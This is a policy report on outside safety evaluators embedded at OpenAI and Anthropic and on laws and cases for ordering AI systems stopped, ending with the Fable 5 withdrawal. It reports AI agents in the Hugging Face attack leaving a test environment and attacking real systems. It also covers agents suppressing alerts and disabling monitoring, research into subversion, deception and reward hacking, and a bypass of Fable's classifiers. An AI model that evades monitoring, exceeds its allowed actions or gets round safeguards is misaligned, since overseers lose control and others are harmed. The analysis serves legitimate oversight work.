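OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's plan to send six people to OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it or its successors under control. Apollo wants to know whether OpenAI's training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when the company uses its models internally, and whether someone reading a model's reasoning could detect it.

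Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score on a task without doing what was asked). According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the work will last six weeks, starting in early December. Its staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' unedited reasoning, many transcripts from past training runs, and safety case documents. The two organisations plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

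METR is to search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of the monitors themselves, still depends on agreement about its scope. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help to monitor and debug training runs. It will share what it learns mainly with OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some of it. The commentator Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

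OpenAI controls access to people as well as to systems. It must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has selected, though it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If any other employee approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

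Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it without either independent proof or an attestation, a formal statement from OpenAI confirming the information. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it, and if OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limits the conclusions. The rule is sensible because engineers can be wrong and gossip is poor evidence. But when Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI learns that somebody has talked, and when the evaluators may speak to only a few people, it might soon work out who.

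Apollo's terms let OpenAI redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI can't redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control of its report but accepted two restrictions. OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction matters because the agents in the Hugging Face incident were running inside OpenAI's own training and tests, and Transluce will have to keep its findings from that setting private.

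Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly if that process isn't enough, and the committee will receive the unredacted report. OpenAI's protocols also address conflicts of interest through disclosures and cooling-off periods. In other industries, a cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between an inspector and a company it inspects, so that the hope of a job doesn't influence an inspection.

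The two companies' arrangements compare as follows.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Who pays? | METR accepts no fee from developers, but gets free use of models | Transluce accepts no fee; OpenAI supplies computing, devices and workspace |
| What can they see? | About what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, privileged material and model architecture | Agreed models, records and periods; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
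| Whom can they interview? | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Apollo can speak to employees OpenAI selects, and may suggest others |
| Who controls publication? | METR, subject to narrow redactions it can dispute in public | The evaluators, subject to redactions; Transluce can't publish on internal-only models |
| Who can end the arrangement? | Anthropic in practice, by withdrawing access; METR can leave | OpenAI in practice, by withdrawing access; Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks |
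| Can they stop anything? | No, but METR can publish a warning | No, but Transluce can take concerns to a board committee |

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Transluce described its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Many outside researchers judged the whole programme the same way. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. An evaluator with the right documents can check the company's claims, but a problem that nobody has written up often comes to light only through a colleague's passing remark.

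Mowshowitz raises a different objection, that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He considers this the main job of an embedded evaluator. METR had proposed a project closer to this, including the chance to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's project is "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

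OpenAI responds that embedded evaluation has no standards yet. A spokesperson told NPR that the company expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time and to help establish good practice for the industry, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the access is deep and covers the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also quotes OpenAI as saying that the scheme supports its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge.

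No common standard exists, as evaluators also told NPR, but Altman's pledge contained its own, the access an employee has. OpenAI could also have looked at METR's proposals or at the terms Anthropic had published a month earlier. The critics are right that OpenAI fell short. OpenAI could more fairly say that these are pilots and that they improve on what came before. When two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones (whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. Four months for a team of six is a big improvement, even without access to Slack.

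The limits on scope are harder to justify than the limits on time. Apollo argued for embedding because the worst problems may turn up where nobody had thought to look. Under its agreement, however, it can investigate only agreed claims about specific models during specified periods. OpenAI may also withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or threaten its intellectual property. If agents misbehave while running on another model or outside those periods, Apollo may never see the evidence. Apollo kept the right to explain these limits publicly, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so a long list of refusals would at least embarrass OpenAI.

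### Three dismissals

By mid-October OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety researchers, who had all been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's ostensible reason, as Mowshowitz summarises it, was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He leaves open whether that justified dismissing them.

If the reason was genuine, it isn't foolish, because a company that lets outsiders into its systems needs its staff to respect the agreed limits, or it will stop letting outsiders in. Koch (2026) took the opposing view in Fortune, treating the dismissals in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so he isn't neutral, but he knows the field.

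The three researchers have since criticised the November scheme, saying that its structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide and that it retreats from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in the week he left, auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He wrote that nobody had a good answer when he asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", given that Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access.

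Without the details of what the three shared, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI was enforcing a reasonable rule or punishing candour. The effect on other staff may be much the same either way. An engineer whom OpenAI has approved to talk to Apollo knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after working with outside evaluators, and may not be sure what staff are allowed to share. The safe course is to answer only what Apollo asks. METR's proposal for private interviews would help, because the company wouldn't know which employee had said what.

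### Who pays the evaluators

METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it does accept free use of their models. It charged no fee for its eleven-week assessment at Anthropic, and used the free tokens (the units in which companies meter the use of a model) mostly to analyse data. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work, which METR has to pay for with money from elsewhere. It is a nonprofit and accepts donations.

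Refusing fees removes the most obvious way for a developer to influence a verdict, though other ties remain. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that free computing and the chance to work with non-public models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some staff of AI developers, and that some people on the project covered by the disclosure had close personal relationships with company staff. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs possible bias against the skills a project needs.

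The ties would be hard to cut even with unlimited money, because the field is so small. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, counts a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to NPR. METR now evaluates both Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies know that it would lose a large part of its subject matter if it lost access to either of them.

The other evaluators have different arrangements. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot at OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and lends it equipment and a workspace. Apollo offers a monitoring product, so AI developers and their customers are potential buyers as well as subjects of study. Goodfire is even closer to the industry. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information cited by Mowshowitz, and Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal is some evidence of independence,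 but OpenAI's interest still puts Goodfire in an awkward position as its evaluator.

Accenture is the clearest case of a conflict. Another part of Anthropic has a business relationship with the firm to promote Anthropic's AI tools to large companies. Accenture would therefore be judging the safety of a product it also helps to sell, and a damaging report could cost it business. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. NPR found that neither company's press release about the partnership addressed the possible conflict. Accenture has many other clients, so it may not strictly depend on Anthropic, but readers of its findings should know about the relationship.

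Evaluators are also weak because they have no bargaining power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that developers "can almost dictate terms", and he wants the law to require outside evaluations. If one evaluator insists on access to Slack, the developer can choose another that doesn't. A common minimum such as AEF-1 would help if every serious evaluator refused to work below it, but SecureBio accepted four days with Astra when the standard suggested twenty. SecureBio probably thought four days were better than none, and it may well have been right.

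### A warning without a stop

Neither company has given its evaluators the power to halt a model. If METR found that a model at Anthropic was sabotaging its own safety tests, it could tell the company and, subject to redactions, the public, but it couldn't pause the model. The autumn's agreements give evaluators nothing close to the stop authority that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose.

Transluce has the most direct route to somebody who could stop a release. OpenAI's board can reverse management's decisions on safety. A board committee will receive Transluce's full report, including what the public can't see, which addresses part of the problem with redactions because the directors won't have to rely on management's summary. The directors may still do nothing, and if the finding concerns a model that OpenAI uses only internally, Transluce can't pressure them by publishing it.

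METR's influence comes mainly from publishing its findings. This works best when a company has made a public promise, because an evaluator can then compare the findings with the promise. METR did this in its third piece of work on Anthropic, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

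METR, an outsider with access to Anthropic's private data, publicly questioned the company's ruling on the subject where the company's own judgment is most open to doubt. Few evaluators of AI companies have been able to do that, but Anthropic still makes the ruling. METR published its review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date the review concerned. The same day, McCandlish announced that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands against its policy.

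## Which public authorities can order an AI system stopped?

METR can publicly disagree with Anthropic about Anthropic's models, but it can't make the company act. Governments can compel companies to act, but an official usually needs a law that grants the power to stop an AI system, and few countries have one.

### Seven laws out of forty

Perez surveyed forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company frameworks whose main purpose is to govern AI. He left out laws about other activities that involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that only ban certain outputs. He checked whether each document lets a public authority order an AI system halted, requires a private party to carry out a halt, or requires developers to build in a way to halt the system. Seven contain a binding provision that does at least one of these things.

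| Law | Who can act | When | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Deployers, providers and national authorities; the European Commission for general-purpose models | A risk or a breach, which the company often judges first | Use of a system, or the sale of a system or model |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The running system |
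| Korea, Framework Act on AI | The science minister | A breach of safety duties, after an investigation | The violation, which may mean the service |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers, providers and state agencies | A serious incident | The running system |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Providers and regulators | Illegal content, or a provider's refusal to correct a violation | The content, or the service |
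| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Providers and regulators | A major security threat, or a refusal to correct a violation | The service |
| California AI Transparency Act | The provider; government lawyers, through a court | A licensee disables the labelling of AI output | That licensee's use |

Korea's older law grants the broadest emergency power. Any agency head can ask a developer, provider or user to trigger a shutdown, and the recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to. But no office is responsible for deciding when to use this power, and Perez doubts that it would work in an emergency. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also require a suspension.

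The figure of seven out of forty understates how far the law provides for stop orders. Thirteen of the forty are American state statutes on companion chatbots that address much the same problem. Another twelve are international documents, technical standards and company frameworks, most of which were never meant to be enforceable. Counting the chatbot statutes as one and excluding those twelve gives seven out of sixteen, which is still under half. One of the seven concerns missing labels.

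### Who has stopped AI systems so far

In Perez's study of AI incidents, nobody stopped the system about four-fifths of the time. The study also shows who stopped it in the remaining cases. The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms kept by a nonprofit. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 cases by what had stopped the system or, where nothing had, what could have. Perez fixed the rules for settling their disagreements before applying them to the full set, and decided some of the harder cases himself. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

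Some of the 972 harms that nobody stopped ended too quickly for anyone to interrupt. In 2016 a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez doesn't count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm is already complete.

In the other 241 incidents, companies withdrew or suspended their own systems 76 times, government agencies ordered a stop 58 times and courts did so 41 times. Platforms and cloud providers cut systems off in 34 cases, and an automatic cutoff inside the system stopped it in 32. Public authorities therefore ordered about two-fifths of the stops. The most consequential order came from the US Federal Aviation Administration, which grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. In 2021 California's Department of Motor Vehicles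 suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars. Both agencies already licensed what they stopped and so had a permission to take away, but no American agency licenses frontier models.

Perez then asked what had been missing in the cases where nothing stopped the system. In 340 cases, somebody could have stopped it and didn't. In the other 632, a stop would have been possible if the means or the authority had existed. Perez attributes 506 of these to missing legal or institutional authority and 126 to missing technology. Missing technology was the more common reason in cases of physical harm, where authority was missing in only 13 of 64, and in cases involving agents, where it was missing in 5 of 35.

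The figure of 506 depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told the models to treat harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, because the main things lacking were a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. He accepts that a reader who gives more weight to the difficulty of filtering such content would call many of these gaps technical. As a test, he reversed the 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement, and the legal share fell from 80% to as low as 68%. But Claude cited the rule in 331 of the 506 cases. On the extreme assumption that all of those were technical gaps, the legal share would be 28%.

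The finding about agents has a different weakness, which is that it provides little evidence about software agents, such as one that deletes files. Of the 30 agent cases that lacked the technology for a stop, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents.

The database also contains only what people report, so it may miss harms that somebody quietly prevented. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of cases, and on whether a stop had been feasible in 60%. Perez rechecked 24 cases chosen for their difficulty, on which the models had agreed, and changed five. His count of who made the 241 stops depends less on these finer judgments. Institutions made 209 of them, which is a reason to look closely at what institutions are allowed to do.

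### What the EU can order

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent is built on another company's model, the Act therefore regulates the agent and the model separately, and a different company may be responsible for each.

For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the Act makes companies responsible first. Under Article 14, the provider must supply a system that a human overseer can halt in a safe state, using "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The deployer assigns the overseer. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, Article 26 requires it to suspend use and tell the provider and the national market surveillance authority. A provider that thinks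 its system breaches the Act must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.

The national authority can order a company to fix, withdraw or recall a risky system within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't comply, the authority itself can ban or recall the system. It can also act against a high-risk system that follows every rule but is still dangerous. A recall may include disabling a system that customers already use, but no authority can order anyone to press the Article 14 stop button. Perez counts four parties with some power to halt a system, and only the national authority is public. The Act specifies whom they must notify and when, but doesn't require any of them to confirm that the system has stopped.

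Many of these duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Article 92 lets the office evaluate a model when the provider's documents aren't enough to determine compliance with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

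Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act requires evaluation findings for a request to reduce risk, but not for a recall. Although the Act calls these measures requests, a provider that refuses can be fined under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that refuses access for an evaluation.

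The Commission evaluates the model, rules on the evidence, orders the remedy and sets the fine. It may also begin a dialogue with the provider before requesting anything, and can close the case by accepting binding commitments, so it largely decides when the provider has done enough. Madison warned against this kind of formal concentration of power. Unlike a developer, the Commission is not judging its own product, but it is likely to be biased towards its own earlier findings.

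Judges provide the outside check on the Commission. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under Article 101. A company normally has two months to ask the EU courts to annul a Commission decision, which stays in force meanwhile unless the judges suspend it. It is less clear whether a company could challenge a "request" before the Commission had fined it for refusing.

The power to withdraw a model applies only to its availability on the European market, so a developer could comply and still sell the model elsewhere or use it in its own laboratory. The power is also poorly suited to models that haven't been released. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran partly on an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The EU's voluntary Code of Practice calls for developers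 to hold back or withdraw a model with unacceptable systemic risks, but each developer decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable.

The Act would also do little for the bookkeeping firm's customer. The firm's agent probably isn't high-risk, and withdrawing the underlying model from all of Europe would be a disproportionate response to one deleted folder.

### What Washington can order

The United States has no federal law for stopping an AI system. Executive Order 14,409, issued in June 2026, directs officials to design a voluntary framework with developers, under which the government could examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before developers release them to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order assigns security tasks to several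 officials but puts none of them in charge.

The government has still held models back. Anthropic withdrew two models that same month because of an export-control directive. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but did so under protest. Perez attributes the delay to voluntary agreements between the developers and a government testing centre.

Consumer law offers a narrower route, because the Federal Trade Commission can have a model destroyed or banned only after a company has broken the law. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, a photo app company that had trained face-recognition software on its users' pictures without proper consent, to delete the resulting models and the data. In 2024 a court order in a case the commission had brought barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. To confirm that a model has been deleted, the commission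 relies on the company's sworn statement. An outsider would struggle to check this, because anyone with access to a model's files can copy them in minutes.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create a dedicated power to order AI systems stopped. It would cover companies that offer outsiders access to an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing and that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. It would exempt personal, academic and non-commercial uses. Companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

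The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". The bill lists four kinds:

- The sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it.
- Unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- A system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
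- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

Three of the four require no actual harm, so the Secretary could act early. The last is very broad, and its reach would depend largely on how literally the Secretary read it.

All four exclude events in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the exemption applied. The government could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The sponsor's draft is dated 13 July 2026, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so the drafters almost certainly did not have it in mind.

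An order would take effect at once. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its operating data, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It could petition the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stand in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the petition would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days.

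Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. A company that only just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so it could not defy an order for long. The largest developers could afford to defy one for some time, and might do so if they thought a court would side with them.

Under the bill, one official would investigate the incident, rule on whether it met the definition, order the halt, hear the first appeal and set the penalty. Congress would receive a report, but the public might learn little, since the bill exempts companies' non-public submissions from freedom of information laws. The bill has no procedure for ending an order once the danger has passed. Putting the emergency decision in one person's hands makes sense, because a committee could lose hours that matter, but it is harder to see why the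 same person should hear the first appeal.

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July, according to the official record. It had one cosponsor and went to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. It had not become law by early October, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

### State laws that produce reports

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, and New York's to an office in its Department of Financial Services. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within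 24 hours.

Both states can penalise a developer that fails to report. But neither law specifies what the recipient must do with the report or gives anyone authority to interrupt the model, so the emergency office could learn that a model was evading its developer's controls and have no legal power to stop it.

As drafted in 2025, two Californian bills would have regulated those who check AI systems, but neither would have turned an audit finding into an order to stop a system. SB 813 would have let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers whose models passed would have had some protection from lawsuits. A private body could have withdrawn a certificate, which could have ended that protection, and the Attorney General could have withdrawn the body's designation. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would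 also have taken reports of auditor misconduct.

State legislators have been reluctant to require a stop even when the danger is immediate. Twelve states require operators of companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but none requires the operator to end the conversation. A failed California bill, the PAUSE Act, would have stopped the chatbot from replying after a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator working for the operator had reviewed the exchange.

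### California goes to court

On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its embedded evaluators, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco under general business law. The suit accuses OpenAI of unfair and fraudulent practices and of creating a public nuisance, which in California means a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.

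Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget reported that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants OpenAI to restore money or property it acquired unfairly and to pay $2,500 for each proven violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a request to shut down a model.

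The penalties alone would have little effect on OpenAI. The complaint says the company reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each time as one violation, each of the two named defendants would owe about $200,000. The order to change its practices would matter far more, because a court can supervise a company for years and punish it for contempt.

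Enforcing such an order can be hard when the defendant controls how to carry it out. Perez gives the example of *Epic v. Apple*, in which a court ordered Apple to allow links from apps to outside payment pages. Apple allowed them but charged a commission on the resulting purchases and added a warning screen that the court found was meant to deter users. The court held Apple in contempt. A judge who ordered OpenAI to build "secure" test environments would need someone who could tell whether they were secure.

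OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published technical and independent reports and its strengthened safeguards. The company has a point about its disclosures, since the count of 80 incidents came from OpenAI. The suit also cites OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers might conclude that reporting less is safer, unless the law requires them to report.

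A lawsuit separates the powers that the Kill Switch Act would combine. The Attorney General gathers the evidence and makes the accusation, and a judge who took no part in the investigation rules on it. But lawsuits are slow. Four months passed between the attack and the suit, and no court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

### A British off switch

In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have created a power to shut down data centres that run AI. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, published by the UK Parliament, would have let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" over data centres and the AI systems they run in a security or operational emergency. Sobel wrote it with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter controls on AI and describes its role in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

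Data-centre operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and rehearse using it. The government would have given them as much notice of a shutdown as possible so that they could challenge the decision in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Before reopening, a data centre would have had to reduce the risk and set up incident monitoring.

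Under the American bill, the first appeal goes to the official who gave the order, whereas Sobel's amendment provided for an appeal to a judge and also set conditions for a restart. The amendment also promised notice, but in an emergency, such as an agent attacking a hospital's network, the longest possible notice may be none, and the operator would reach the High Court only after the shutdown. Computer Weekly mentions a challenge only by operators, but the AI system's developer might be a different company from the data-centre operator.

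Eleven MPs supported the amendment, but the government didn't endorse it. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones later proposed a similar one in the House of Lords, and the government resisted that too, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", as reported in Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. The objection has practical force, because shutting down a data centre to stop a dangerous system could also cut off banks and other businesses that use it, and an agent on servers abroad would keep running. The government's own amendment, tabled on 19 October, aims to prevent further AI cyber incidents by learning how they happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

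Another peer, Lord Tarassenko, has proposed amendments on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* gives the Hugging Face attack as one of his reasons. The institute has seen similar behaviour itself. In July it reported that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people on nineteen occasions across ten evaluation runs.

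### Countries that can test but not stop

Many bodies can test a model but can't act on the results. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked at jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, that host no frontier developer but have some influence through their markets or rules. Using laws, guidance, strategies and draft legislation up to 30 July 2026, they recorded what each one had on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, banning dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents.

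Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of all the provisions are in binding law. Almost no evaluation body in the sample has the power to act on what it finds. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study places a binding evaluation duty on companies that develop models. The prohibitions far more often cover what people do with an AI system than what the system can do, so enforcement tends to come only after somebody has done harm.

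The study is a working paper, and its data are still being revised. It also counts provisions, and one strong law may matter more than a dozen weak ones. But the gap between testing and enforcing is so wide that reclassifying a few provisions would not close it.

Some of this weakness comes from having no frontier developer. A country without one can't license or tax the company that trains the model, and a developer that dislikes its rules can stop selling there. Schwab and colleagues discuss policy analyst Anton Leicht's argument that these countries should therefore focus on how organisations within their borders use AI. They reply that each country could still close some of its own gaps without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to ban. A government could, for example, let its evaluation body suspend the use of a model in hospitals or public offices based on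 its findings. The developer would keep its model but lose those customers until the evaluators were satisfied.

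## What can go wrong when one party both judges and halts?

In June 2026 the US government forced two frontier models offline without any law written for the purpose. A few senior officials decided that the models were dangerous, ordered the shutdown and set the terms for bringing the models back. They may have been right about the danger, but as Perez notes, they disclosed no specific finding that anyone else could check.

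### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to approved organisations, which used it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Fable 5 was for the general public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screened its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would probably still be a long way from anything dangerous.

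Researchers at Amazon found a way past them within days and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the government's response back to that conversation. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

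On Friday 12 June, officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes and wouldn't explain the threat. Politico, as relayed by Digital Today, reported that the administration asked for a withdrawal within 24 hours and Anthropic refused. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

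Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as customers abroad. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious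 activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Sobhan adds in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Amazon found the problem, Bessent and other officials judged it serious, and Lutnick ordered the stop and set the terms of return. Anthropic could argue with them, but it had no say in the decision.

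### Was the danger real?

Lutnick's letter warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A couple of weeks earlier, the White House had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic withdrew the access, and a source close to the company said the threat had been unnecessary, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

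David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, gave a fuller public justification. He said a trusted partner of both sides had shown that a user could get past Fable's safeguards and obtain something like a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Other officials complained that the company hadn't taken the warning seriously.

Anthropic replied that the bypass amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which people who defend software do every day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such tricks, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. When the company later tested the bypass task on other models, several less capable ones found the same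 flaws, and every model tested could write the one attack demonstration that Fable had produced.

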